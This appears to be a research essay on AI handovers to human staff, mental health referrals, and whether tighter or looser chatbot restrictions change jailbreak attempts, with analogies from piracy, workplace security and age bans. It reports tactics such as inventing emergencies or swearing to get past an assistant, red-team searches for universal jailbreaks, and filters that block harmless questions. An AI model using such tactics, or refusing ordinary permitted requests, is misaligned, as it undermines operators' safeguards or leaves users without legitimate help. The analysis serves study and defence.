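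Wang and colleagues then looked at how each chat had passed to a person. One monitoring program checked for requests the AI could not handle, and another for signs of frustration. Workers could also step in on their own judgement. The table compares each kind of AI chat with similar chats that a person handled throughout.

| How the chat passed to a person | Chats | Length of chat | Customers who made contact again | Rating (1 to 5) |
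|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program detected a request beyond the AI | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Program detected frustration | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker chose to step in | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3 points (borderline) | Down 0.52 |
| No handover | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

The paper gives the changes in length as 19%, 41%, 10% and 65%, but these are coefficients on a logarithmic scale read directly as percentages. The table shows the converted percentages.

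When the AI had reached the limit of what it could do, a person could rescue the chat completely, though this took some time. Once the customer was frustrated, this mostly failed. Handovers prompted by frustration tended to come late in the conversation, while the other two kinds came much earlier, and Wang and colleagues conclude that timing largely explains the difference.

The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Alibaba randomised which workers had the AI, but not when chats were handed over, which depended on the programs and the workers. The researchers matched chats on factors such as the type of problem, the worker's record and the mood of the customer's first message. But in every chat in the second row, the customer became frustrated later on, which probably didn't happen in many of the matched chats. Some of those frustrated customers might have given anybody a low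 rating. Workers who chose to step in may also have picked the chats they thought they could save.

The last row shows that customers who stayed with the AI throughout were no more likely to come back with the same problem, yet they rated the chat almost as low as the frustrated customers did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the AI's style of communication. So a handover may please people partly because they prefer talking to a person, whether or not the person solves more problems.

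### What the workers did with angry customers

Workers tried less hard when they took over a chat from a frustrated customer than when the handover was technical. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0, and took a second longer over each reply. Wang and colleagues scored the transcripts with a language model, which classified workers as proactive in 44% of the frustrated chats and 57% of the technical ones. Workers also offered vaguer solutions in the frustrated chats, but they were just as empathetic.

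The researchers suspect that workers gave up on chats that seemed beyond repair. Pay may have contributed. Alibaba multiplied workers' pay by a quality bonus for chats outside the AI's scope, but paid by volume for routine chats. A worker who spent twenty minutes winning back a furious customer would apparently have earned no more than one who closed the chat quickly.

After a handover, a customer's hostility can also fall on a member of staff, where the assistant's logs don't record it. Wang and colleagues did not measure abuse of workers, but they warn that a specialist team for failed AI chats would face frustrated customers all day, which could exhaust the team emotionally. Mixing these chats with others also benefits other customers. Workers who had the AI were interrupted less during the chats it couldn't take, and ratings of those chats rose by 0.09 points.

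Perhaps some customers should never be sent to the AI. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas in which AI assistance sped up replies and improved customers' mood in some chats, but worked poorly when the company had already failed the customer once.

### Getting through to a person

Customers want the option of reaching a person even when they like the technology. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner, 50% said generative AI made customer service easier, and 87% said companies using it must offer a way to reach a human agent (Davison, 2026, *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human*).

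A slow handover can cause the anger it is meant to prevent. In the camera experiments, the story about waiting on hold made people angry. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a survey that asked 1,001 American adults for their main complaint about customer service. About 26% chose a bot that doesn't understand them, 23% chose long hold times and 13% chose repeated transfers. Moving people from a bad chatbot to a long queue replaces the first complaint with the second. The Alibaba experiment largely avoided this problem because the supervising worker was already assigned to the chat.

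Handover offers made after several failures will also come too late for many customers. More than half of the respondents in the American survey would give an automated system three minutes at most, and many of the Taiwanese bank's customers who gave up on its chatbot did so after one failure.

From 1 January 2027, California will require some companies to connect customers who ask for a person within 15 minutes or book them a callback within one business day, as Faisal (2026) explains in *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*. The law, Assembly Bill 1609, covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that offer Californians a customer service chatbot. It also forbids them to present the chatbot as human, and fines run up to $5,000 per violation. *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the law as a way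 out for customers stuck in a "chatbot loop".

Companies have commercial reasons to resist handovers because they use AI to save on staff, but some of those incentives are changing. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges its clients for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS. *Companies reverse AI-driven layoffs as human workers return* (The American Bazaar, 2026) reports that some companies have rehired people after AI-driven layoffs because they still needed human expertise to maintain quality. This rehiring extends beyond customer service, and it isn't evidence that customers became less hostile.

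### Acting up to get a person

If a company hands over only the customers who sound angry, it gives everyone else a reason to sound angry. In a survey of Americans described by Tangermann, more than half admitted trying to get round an automated agent. Of those, 44% had shouted "human" or "person" down the phone. Another figure, 17%, is for people who had used swear words to "break free", but it isn't clear whether this is a share of everyone surveyed or only of those who had tried to get round the agent. In the second case, it would be roughly one in eleven adults. Parloa, which sponsored the survey, sells AI customer service agents and stands to gain if companies think that existing ones are bad.

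"Getting round" an agent here means reaching a person. Shouting "human" is a plain request for one, but these people describe swearing as a tactic. An operator reading the transcripts would count the swearing as hostility caused by a bad answer, when the customer might have sworn calmly, having learned that it works.

None of these studies tracked whether customers swear sooner once swearing has got them a person, so it is only plausible that they learn to do this. But Alibaba's frustration monitor would reward swearing, as would any system that uses insults as the signal for a handover. The obvious fix is to honour a polite request for a person at least as quickly as a rude one. Monitoring for frustration can then serve as a backup for customers who don't know they can ask.

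Holding back handovers could itself cause jailbreak attempts. If an operator tells its assistant to suggest three help pages before transferring anyone, a customer might invent an emergency to skip them, deceiving the assistant into breaking a rule. The attempt would be reactive, and the operator could prevent it by dropping the rule.

### Referrals in mental health conversations

An AI assistant that refuses someone in a mental health crisis usually gives a referral, but the person may be in no state to follow it up. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed six users and ten professionals. On a scale where 4 meant neither helpful nor harmful, users rated a set of refusals at 3.64 on average and professionals at 4.07. Both groups together expected worse effects in the short term (3.49) than in the long term (4.07). Most of the refusals came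 from complaints in the press and on Reddit, which probably lowered the scores.

The best example of a referral that worked in the end involves the man whose first reaction to a refusal was "how dare you?" He had felt as though he was losing a friend. He later said, "Looking back, ChatGPT did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance," and wished he had listened without getting angry. But he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, which he knew made the advice easier to take.

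For others the advice was useless or insulting. The older man who had been chatting about alcohol said he had a telephone, knew he could see a doctor and did not need an assistant to tell him so. A disabled woman was upset by suggestions such as taking a walk outside. She was also wary of being referred to 988, the American crisis line, because it had once checked her location and a call can bring the police to the door. Crisis lines do sometimes trace callers and send officers when they think somebody is in immediate danger, so she had reason to avoid the people she was referred to.

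The professionals mostly favoured referrals anyway, because they thought an unpredictable AI reply was too risky in a crisis. One acknowledged that a bare phone number could feel to users as if "the AI is hanging up on them". She suggested asking the user which of two crisis services they would rather contact. Another imagined the assistant asking permission to pass on the user's phone number so that somebody could call back, which would turn the referral into a handover.

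California's rules for the two situations differ in a similar way. The customer service law requires large companies to connect customers to a person, while Tang and colleagues note that Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, requires companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. They worry that rules like this one encourage standard messages that protect the company legally and ignore the user's circumstances.

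Users can also resent a handover they did not choose. One professional said that when she has to report a client's suicidal plans, the client often feels betrayed and resolves to tell her nothing more in case she calls the police again. She can usually repair the relationship over time, but she doubted that an AI could. If she is right, automatic alerts might lead some people to hide what they are going through from the assistant, and counting insults would not detect this form of adversarial behaviour.

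None of the six users described tricking the assistant, but one woman said she preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject because they showed her that something she had said was "tripping the system". She wanted to understand what was happening to a companion she relied on, but the same knowledge would help anyone who wanted to rephrase. Tang and colleagues point out that designers currently give little thought to what should happen when a user persists.

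### Where there is someone to hand over to

The Alibaba results suggest that the person who takes over needs the power to solve the problem. The worker in the refund case could look up the order and return the money. A worker who could only apologise would have offered more sympathy but left the problem unsolved. The worker could also see the conversation so far, so the customer didn't have to start again. This seems sensible, but the experiment can't show how much it helped, because it had no comparison group of customers who had to repeat themselves.

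Most general-purpose assistants have no person to hand users over to. A bank employs people who know about bank accounts. But someone who asks a general assistant about storing cleaning products, then about a will, then about a gory scene for a novel would need three different experts, and the company that runs the assistant employs none of them to answer users. Taobao had about 38,000 service workers in 2024 for shopping problems alone. A general assistant's realistic options are a better answer, a clearer refusal or a well-chosen referral.

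None of these studies measured jailbreak attempts, although Alibaba's AI was built on a language model and so could have been a target. Huang and Dootson looked at aggression, Wang and colleagues at ratings, repeat contact and mood, and Tang and colleagues at how refusals felt. The claim that handover reduces jailbreak attempts is therefore an inference. Handover should work for customers like the man locked out of his account, who have a legitimate goal and would take any route to it, but it offers nothing to somebody who opens with a copied jailbreak prompt for fun.

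A timely handover could also attract impostors. The man at the bank may be one, and he might find a tired employee easier to persuade than a chatbot that refuses every time. If he gives up on the chatbot, asks for a person and talks his way into the account, the assistant's log will contain one fewer jailbreak attempt even though the fraud succeeded.

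## What happens to attempts when restrictions are tightened or loosened?

The number of jailbreak attempts can rise even while a restriction is working. Suppose 100 people each want a forbidden reply and keep trying until they get it or have failed five times. If each try has a one in two chance of success, they make about 194 attempts, and about 97 people succeed. If the operator then adds a filter that cuts the chance to one in ten, the same people make about 410 attempts, because most of them have to keep trying, and about 41 succeed.

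Harm depends on what each success produces as well as on the number of successes. If 40 of the 41 successes produced a rude poem about the company and one produced help with a fraud, nearly all the harm came from the help with fraud. An operator that passes risky requests to a weaker model may reduce harm without changing the number of attempts or successes, because each success is less useful to an attacker.

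Operators use filters and stricter training mainly to reduce successful attempts and harm. Warnings and bans can also reduce the number of attempts, by deterring people or removing their access. The effect of tighter limits on the number of attempts is hard to predict. People who keep failing may give up, but reactance theory predicts that some will try harder, and a filter that blocks harmless requests gives more people a reason to try to get around it.

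### Two million public conversations

Aldan Creo and colleagues, who wrote *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for changes over time. They combined 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, but only WildChat had dates covering a long enough period to show a trend. Automatic tools scored the messages for toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a conversation as a jailbreak if the user's side scored above 0.5, and as a successful one if the assistant's side did too. About 5% of conversations counted as jailbreaks, and a third of those as successful.

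In June 2023 the assistants' replies became modestly less toxic, and they stayed that way. A randomly chosen reply from after the drop would be less toxic than one from before it about 61% of the time. Users' messages stayed about as toxic as before. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and conclude that the assistants became safer while users' behavior didn't change.

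Users' toxicity neither fell nor rose after June 2023, which suggests that attempts did not respond much to the stricter models. But the stricter models could also have discouraged some users from trying and provoked others to try harder, with the two effects cancelling out.

Toxicity is also a poor measure of jailbreaking. The woman who falsely claimed to work for the hardware shop's safety team would not count, because her message was polite. The student who called ChatGPT a "dumbass" probably would, as would someone who asked for an explicit story without using any trick. Creo and colleagues chose this definition because they considered intent too hard to measure in such data.

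The finding that users' toxicity was stable is also less solid than it sounds. The average change was close to zero, but individual changes varied so much that some were probably nearly as large as the drop in the assistants' toxicity. The average could therefore mask a real response in the weeks after the update. WildChat's conversations are also public, which would deter many people with something to hide, and the models are more than three years old.

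### What filters have achieved

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on filters. It mainly tests whether anyone can find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers but refused too many harmless requests. A revised version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It also needed 23.7% more computing power, and testers in a public competition found one universal jailbreak, as Anthropic acknowledged when it introduced a successor in January 2026.

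*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this successor refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The new filter therefore appears to block attacks better while refusing other users less often, although the 0.05% includes refusals of harmful requests and so isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure.

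These results are about successful attacks. Anthropic invited the testers to attack the system, so their hours can't be used to tell whether ordinary users tried less often once the filter was in place. A competition with a prize for breaking a filter also prompts attempts that people would not otherwise make.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has filters that detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a filter detects such a request, the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of outside testing, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Another outside tester sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, some disguised using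 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It wants to make them slow and difficult enough to catch before anyone uses them widely. A filter with this aim can succeed even if determined attackers make more attempts than before, as in the example of the 100 people.

Passing a request to a weaker model may provoke people less than refusing it. Someone who asks what a blood test result means still gets an answer, and may not need a better one. Anthropic calls this a far better experience than an outright refusal, which seems right, but it has not published a comparison of what users did after each. A user who learns that a weaker model answered still has a reason to reword the question until the stronger one does.

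According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 launched with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, because the company wanted to release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise filter. Anthropic introduced the new filter on 7 August 2026, and in testing it reduced switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. People could then ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and school biology, but virology, toxicology and the design of molecules remained off limits.

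That change would be a good test of whether unmet needs cause attempts, because many people with ordinary medical questions got better help on a known date while the limits on the most dangerous subjects stayed. If frustration had been driving these people to trick the filter, attempts on everyday biology should have fallen in the following weeks. Anthropic reported how switches changed, but not how attempts changed.

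### Warnings, pauses and bans

A fall in the number of attempts in an operator's logs while an account is temporarily banned doesn't show that its owner has been deterred. The owner can't make attempts from that account during the ban, but may open another account or go to a different service.

OpenAI has recently added several restrictions of this kind. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced measures to interrupt people looking for abusive material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT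 warns the person of the consequences and directs them to help, while OpenAI deletes the conversation and pauses their access to ChatGPT for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities.

Neither announcement included figures on how many people try again. OpenAI disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no baseline, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The number could rise because more people planned violence, detection improved or OpenAI lowered its threshold. According to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*, OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. It would be useful for that report to include the share of warned users who try again.

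The closest published measurement comes from *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024), which studied people in the UK who searched Pornhub using terms linked to child sexual abuse material. From February 2021, such a search brought up a warning that the material was illegal. From March 2022, a simple scripted chatbot also appeared and offered to direct the person to Stop It Now, an anonymous counselling service. The site switched the chatbot off for four weeks in summer 2023.

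| Month | What appeared after a flagged search | Flagged searches per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning | 101 |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 80 |
| July 2023 | Warning, with the chatbot switched off | 88 |

Flagged searches fell by a fifth after the chatbot arrived, but switching it off reversed only about a third of that drop. Something else probably caused part of the drop, since these searches were becoming rarer throughout the project. The site had also changed the wording of the warning in May and June 2023. The study has no figures from before the first warning, so it can't show the effect of the warning alone.

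About 2.2 million sessions triggered a warning over a year, and 82% of them triggered only one. Scanlan and colleagues think many of the people in those sessions were deterred. But some flagged terms were ambiguous, and a person who used one innocently would have had no reason to repeat the search. The researchers also counted browser sessions, so someone who switched to private browsing and carried on would appear as a new person with a first warning. In another 5,637 sessions, people kept searching for flagged terms despite repeated warnings.

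The chatbot appeared around 2.8 million times, but only 1,656 people asked it for more information, and about 68 calls or chats to the counselling service could be traced to it. These numbers are far too small to explain a drop of a fifth in searches, so if the chatbot reduced searches, it probably did so mainly as a second warning. Scanlan and colleagues suggest that it should transfer people directly to a live chat with a counsellor.

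Joel Scanlan was among those who advised OpenAI on its new warnings, so the results from Pornhub may give a reasonable idea of what OpenAI expects. But they are a poor guide to how warnings affect someone like the hardware shop's customer, who has done nothing wrong and may take a warning as an accusation.

### Rerouting and the missing adult mode

Researchers can use policy changes as natural experiments by comparing behaviour before and after them. In September 2025 OpenAI changed which model answered some messages in ChatGPT. On 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it promised that conversations showing acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, which takes longer to work through its reply, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's tests had found that such models follow safety rules more consistently and are harder to trick.

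OpenAI had begun testing the switch by 28 September, according to a statement from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, quoted by Willison (2025). The switch applied to one message at a time. The Decoder noted that it now covered any "sensitive or emotional topics", a much broader category than acute distress, and that users would find out about it only if they asked. According to an October document from OpenAI (2025), the system was in use. By then, it sent distressed users who had chosen a model without extended reasoning to a fast model, GPT-5 Instant.

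Turley was responding to what he called "strong reactions" from users. Reactance theory predicts anger from people who had chosen a model and lost it without being told. Some may have hidden how they felt to keep their preferred model. OpenAI did not publish counts of this behaviour, or of jailbreak attempts, from before and after the change.

Even with full access to the logs, the effect would be hard to isolate. The messages sent to a different model came from people who were upset, so those people can't simply be compared with everyone else. The change was also both a restriction and an effort to help users better, so if attempts fell, it could be because the new model was harder to trick or because its replies were kinder.

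A looser policy on adult content would have been an easier test, since explicit role-play is a common reason for trying to get round a filter. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would allow erotica for verified adults. The launch was delayed from December to early 2026, and in March 2026 OpenAI shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes objections from employees, advisers and investors. It also reports that the system for estimating users' ages was wrong about one time in ten, and that models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in September 2026 there was still no launch date and the old limits still applied.

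So there is no period after the change to compare with the period before it. But OpenAI had told adults they would soon be able to get erotica, then missed its December date and cancelled the plan in March. If unexpected setbacks provoke chatbot users, OpenAI's logs might contain more attempts to get erotica after either event.

Comparing ChatGPT with a more permissive rival would not show why attempts rise or fall when restrictions change. TechSpot contrasts ChatGPT with Grok, which is known for its "Spicy" mode and looser limits. People who want explicit content have good reason to choose Grok. Fewer attempts on Grok might mean that it had met a need, or only that users no longer needed a trick to get the same request granted.

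The recent changes below have clearer dates, though each has a complication.

| Date | Change | Why attempts before and after may not be comparable |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2026 | Anthropic loosens Fable 5's biology filter | Blocked users were already getting answers from a weaker model |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI moves users it believes are under 18 to a stricter ChatGPT | Some adults will be moved by mistake |
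| 30 October 2026 | OpenAI announces tighter limits on violent content and weapons | An ended conversation can't contain any further attempts |
| 16 November 2026 | OpenAI announces warnings and 24-hour pauses | A paused user can't try again that day from the same account |

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes the second change, which may be the most useful for studying unmet needs. Under the October rules, teenagers lose access to practical information about weapons even when their question seems harmless. Some will have legitimate questions, perhaps for a history project or a museum visit, that ChatGPT would have answered before. None of the companies has published data on attempts from before and after any of these dates.

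### When one success matters most

The best argument for restriction is that faster replies and friendlier refusals won't deter some attackers. Anthropic points out that criminals could make money from cyberattacks, so they have a strong incentive to get round its filters. In biology, the company argues that a single misuse could be catastrophic, and that skilled attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. A more helpful assistant might make that work easier.

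Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 attempts a month. Ten come from people who could cause serious harm, and each of those ten has a one-in-ten chance of success, so on average one dangerous attempt succeeds each month. If better service persuaded 5,000 of the other users to stop, that rate would not change. If a stricter filter cut the chance of success to one in a hundred but annoyed people into making 2,000 extra harmless attempts, about one dangerous attempt would succeed every ten months. The second policy is better for public safety, even though it leaves the operator with more than twice as many attempts as the first.

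This argument is strong for weapons and serious cyberattacks but much weaker for a delivery company's chatbot, where the worst result may be an embarrassing poem. And it justifies a filter only where the filter stops dangerous requests. Fable 5's first biology filter also blocked questions about lab results, and Anthropic knew this would frustrate people with legitimate questions. It accepted that frustration for a few weeks because the alternative was to delay the model.

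Some of that burden on legitimate users can be avoided without giving attackers more access. Anthropic now has a verification programme that lets life scientists use its models with looser limits on biology. An attacker could still impersonate a scientist, but would have to get past the verification process as well as the model.

### Finding malicious attempts among harmless ones

Reducing harmless attempts can also make restrictions work better. Suppose a filter examines 100 malicious attempts and 10,000 harmless ones, and flags 90% of the malicious attempts and half of the harmless ones. That produces 90 correct flags and 5,000 false alarms, so only 1.8% of the flagged attempts are malicious. If better help halved the number of harmless attempts, false alarms would fall to 2,500 and the malicious share would rise to 3.5%.

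The filter catches no more attackers than before, but the people who review its flags waste less time. If they check 1,000 random flags a month, they will find about 18 malicious attempts in the first case and 35 in the second.

A more accurate filter can have the same effect. If it wrongly flagged a quarter of harmless attempts instead of half, the share would also be 3.5%, without any change in users' behavior.

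| Change | Malicious flags | Harmless flags | Malicious share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| A sixth fewer harmless attempts | 90 | 4,167 | 2.1% |
| Half as many harmless attempts | 90 | 2,500 | 3.5% |
| Filter makes half as many mistakes | 90 | 2,500 | 3.5% |
| Half as many attempts and half as many mistakes | 90 | 1,250 | 6.7% |

OpenAI reports an improvement of this kind in its new tool for detecting images of child sexual abuse. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI estimated that the tool would flag 48% fewer images than the old one while finding about as many abusive ones, making a flagged image about twice as likely to show abuse. False alarms remain common in some settings. At invideo AI, which tried the tool early, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

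Halving harmless attempts through better help would be much harder, because refusals caused at most about a sixth of all attempts in the public chat logs. If better help removed a sixth of the harmless attempts, the malicious share of all attempts would rise only from 1.8% to 2.1%. An operator whose customers mostly have practical problems might be able to remove a larger share of the harmless attempts this way.

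False alarms matter more when a flag automatically leads to a punishment. In the original example, pausing every flagged account for a day would stop 90 malicious attempts from going further, but it would also lock out the people behind 5,000 harmless ones. Some of those people would have started with a reasonable question that the assistant had wrongly refused.

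## What do piracy, workplace security and age limits show about service and restriction?

AI companies have not published counts of jailbreak attempts from before and after they changed their limits. Economists have made this comparison for online piracy, where people also break rules to get something they want. Television networks have added programmes to legal services and withdrawn them, and courts have blocked pirate sites, on known dates, so there are figures on how piracy changed with both legal supply and enforcement.

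Researchers have measured piracy much more than they have measured how employees get around security rules or how teenagers get past age limits. But many of these employees and teenagers are trying to finish a task or regain access to a service they rely on, so they resemble an assistant's users in ways that pirates don't.

### Taking programmes away and adding them

In 2007 the television network NBC wanted more control over what Apple's iTunes store charged for downloads of its programmes. Apple refused, and NBC's older programmes left the store on 1 December. Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010), in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, used the dispute to measure what happens to piracy when a legal source disappears. They compared daily pirated downloads of NBC's programmes with those of programmes from ABC, CBS and Fox, which stayed on iTunes, for two weeks before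 and after the removal. The download figures came from Mininova, then the most popular index of files for the file-sharing system BitTorrent.

Piracy of NBC's programmes rose by 11.4% relative to the others, with a margin of error from 3.4% to 19.4%. Piracy of the two groups had followed similar trends until the removal began. In the same weeks of 2008, when no network left the store, there was no such rise.

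The increase was about 45,000 downloads a day (the paper's figure of 48,000 doesn't quite match its own inputs), roughly twice the 23,000 NBC episodes that iTunes had been selling each day. Danaher and colleagues suggest that the main barrier to piracy is getting started. People have to learn the software and get over any scruples, but after that each download takes almost no effort or money. A customer who used to buy two episodes a week might learn to pirate because of the removal and then download six. However, the margin of error extends down to 13,500 downloads a day, so the increase may have been smaller than the lost sales.

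If people form habits with assistants in the same way, a user who learns a trick to get past one mistaken refusal may keep using it, even for requests the assistant would have granted without it.

When NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, researchers could check whether restoring supply reverses the rise in piracy. Piracy of NBC's programmes fell by 7.7% relative to the other networks', but this wasn't statistically significant, and a new television season was starting at the same time. Danaher and colleagues think a fall smaller than the earlier rise fits their explanation, since people who have learned to pirate have less reason to go back to buying. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a tenth, so piracy may have returned fully to its old level.

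The removal had no detectable effect on sales of NBC's DVDs on Amazon. People who lost the downloads seem to have wanted other downloads rather than DVDs. Similarly, if an assistant refuses a question and offers a telephone number, a user who wanted a written answer at midnight may not accept the number as a substitute.

The evidence that adding supply reduces piracy is weaker. On 6 July 2009 ABC put nine series on Hulu, an American site that at the time streamed programmes free with short advertisements. Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Media Markets in the Digital Age*, compared piracy of those nine with piracy of 62 series whose availability on Hulu did not change. In the four weeks after ABC added its series, piracy of them fell by about 18% more than piracy of the others.

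With only nine series, a difference that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Shorter periods gave similar estimates with slightly less uncertainty, and the same weeks of 2008 gave a difference of only 2%. Hulu carried only the latest five episodes of each series, and the study measured piracy of only those episodes, so it can't show whether viewers also stopped pirating older ones. Similarly, an assistant that gets better at medical questions might not reduce attempts on other subjects.

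### Blocking pirate sites

Enforcement has sometimes worked too, especially when it targeted many sites at once. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied three rounds of court-ordered blocks in Britain, using data from a company that pays people to let it track their browsing. Because the blocks covered nearly all internet users, the researchers had no unaffected group to use as a control. They compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users and non-users, whom the blocks would affect less.

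| Blocks | Affected users' visits to other pirate sites | Their visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, May 2012 | Up for other BitTorrent sites | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, November 2013 | Down for sites that store files, but not for BitTorrent sites | Up 8% |
| 53 sites, November 2014 | Down | Up 7% to 12% |

Danaher and colleagues think the number of sites that disappear matters because finding new ones takes effort. Users who lose one popular site probably know another, but if 19 disappear, they may have to search for unfamiliar sites and risk a virus, and paying starts to look like less trouble. Fear of enforcement seems a less likely explanation, because it should have reduced visits to every kind of pirate site, and visits to the remaining BitTorrent sites did not fall in 2013.

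Legal alternatives also improved between the blocks. Netflix launched in Britain only in January 2012, and several paid streaming services were still new when the Pirate Bay block began that May. That block may have failed partly because users had less to switch to. If so, the later blocks worked because they were combined with good legal alternatives, and the study can't show what effect either would have had alone.

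The gains were also small. The 2014 increase amounts to one extra visit to a paid service every four to six months for each affected user. Smith's *Website Blocking Revisited* estimated that the same blocks cut total piracy by 22% among affected users. Heavy users' visits to the unblocked pirate sites were already declining slightly, so some of that fall might have happened anyway. For that reason, the 2020 paper doesn't estimate how much visits to those sites fell. It also followed people for only three months after each block. The research centre behind it receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, the film industry's trade body, although the researchers say the work had no outside oversight.

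Closing a single pirate site can increase use of a legal service. In November 2015 Brazilian police shut down MegafilmesHD, the country's most visited pirate site. Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025), in *From Bootleg to Binge*, followed 2,557 internet users for three months before and after the shutdown. Affected users made 20% more visits to similar pirate sites, but they also made 6% more visits to Netflix. Students and unemployed people were the least likely to move to Netflix, probably because of the price.

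Penalties aimed at individuals have also raised legal sales. A French law of 2009 gave people caught sharing files two warnings, and after a third offence a court could fine them or cut off their internet access for up to a month. In their 2015 chapter, Danaher and colleagues report that the law raised digital music sales in France by 22% to 25% once it was widely known. A similar Swedish law raised music sales by 36%, but according to Danaher and colleagues' paper on British blocking, the gain lasted only six months and disappeared when enforcement became lax. The warnings and pauses that OpenAI announced in November 2026 may likewise deter people for as long as they expect the company to act.

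When an AI company tightens its own limits, refused users can try another company's assistant or run an open model at home, much as people can visit other sites when a court blocks one for piracy. Visits to the blocked British sites fell by 88% in 2014, and the attempts in an AI company's logs might fall as sharply while people went elsewhere.

### Staff who work around security

Pirates mostly want entertainment. Employees who break security rules often want to get on with their work. Call centre staff, for example, typed in dummy data to get a customer a price.

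Anne Adams and Angela Sasse argued in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999) that stricter password rules could make a system less secure. Through a questionnaire and interviews, they found that staff had to remember several passwords and change them often, so they wrote them down or chose nearly identical ones. They also found that security departments told staff little about real threats, so people had to guess which rules mattered.

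Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham developed the idea further in *The Compliance Budget* (2008), after interviewing 17 employees of two large companies. They argue that each employee will tolerate only so much effort for the organisation's security. Each rule uses up some of that tolerance, and when it runs out, the employee stops complying.

In an invented example, a clerk will put up with ten minutes of security work a day. Logging in takes six minutes and encrypting files takes three, so the clerk does both. The company then adds a four-minute check on email attachments, which brings the total to 13 minutes, and the clerk stops encrypting files. Encryption protected the company more than the new check does, so the company is now less secure than it was before it added the check.

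For assistants, the theory implies that needless refusals make users less willing to accept justified ones. An employee whose company assistant has refused three harmless questions may be more willing to lie to it when it rightly refuses to disclose a colleague's salary. If so, an operator would do best to have its assistant refuse only requests that could do real harm. Interviews about company security make this plausible, but they don't test it.

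Many employees also use AI tools that their company hasn't approved. *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, found that workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. Even if every company without a subscription had such workers, at least 30% of all the companies surveyed had both a subscription and workers using personal tools, which is at least three quarters of the companies with a subscription.

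The official tools may still have reduced the use of personal ones, because a company would count towards the 90% whether ten of its employees used personal tools or a thousand did. To measure the effect, a company would have to track employees before and after they got the approved tool, and compare them with colleagues still waiting for it. The tool's quality would also matter, since an approved assistant that refuses ordinary work gives people a reason to keep using their own.

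### Bans that leave the demand in place

Australia's social media ban, which took effect on 10 December 2025, requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. For *From Phreaking to Sneaking*, Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 15 children aged 12 to 16 between December 2025 and February 2026. Some had never had to prove their age, and others had lost an account but got back in within days. Children also described giving false ages, opening new accounts and getting older relatives to pass age checks.

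Fifteen children are too few to show how common this was, and some may have exaggerated in front of their friends. But Nansen and colleagues also cite a survey by Australia's online safety regulator, in which parents reported that roughly 70% of the children who had accounts on the main platforms could still use them. The other 30% or so could not, so the ban had some effect.

None of the children in the groups reported moving to a platform outside the ban. One 12-year-old said there was "no kind of alternate version of TikTok". Some of the children had lied about their age years earlier because platforms already restricted children under 13, so giving a false birthday was familiar to them when the new checks came. Anyone studying only the new ban would classify this as up-front deception, even though these children had learned to do it under an older restriction.

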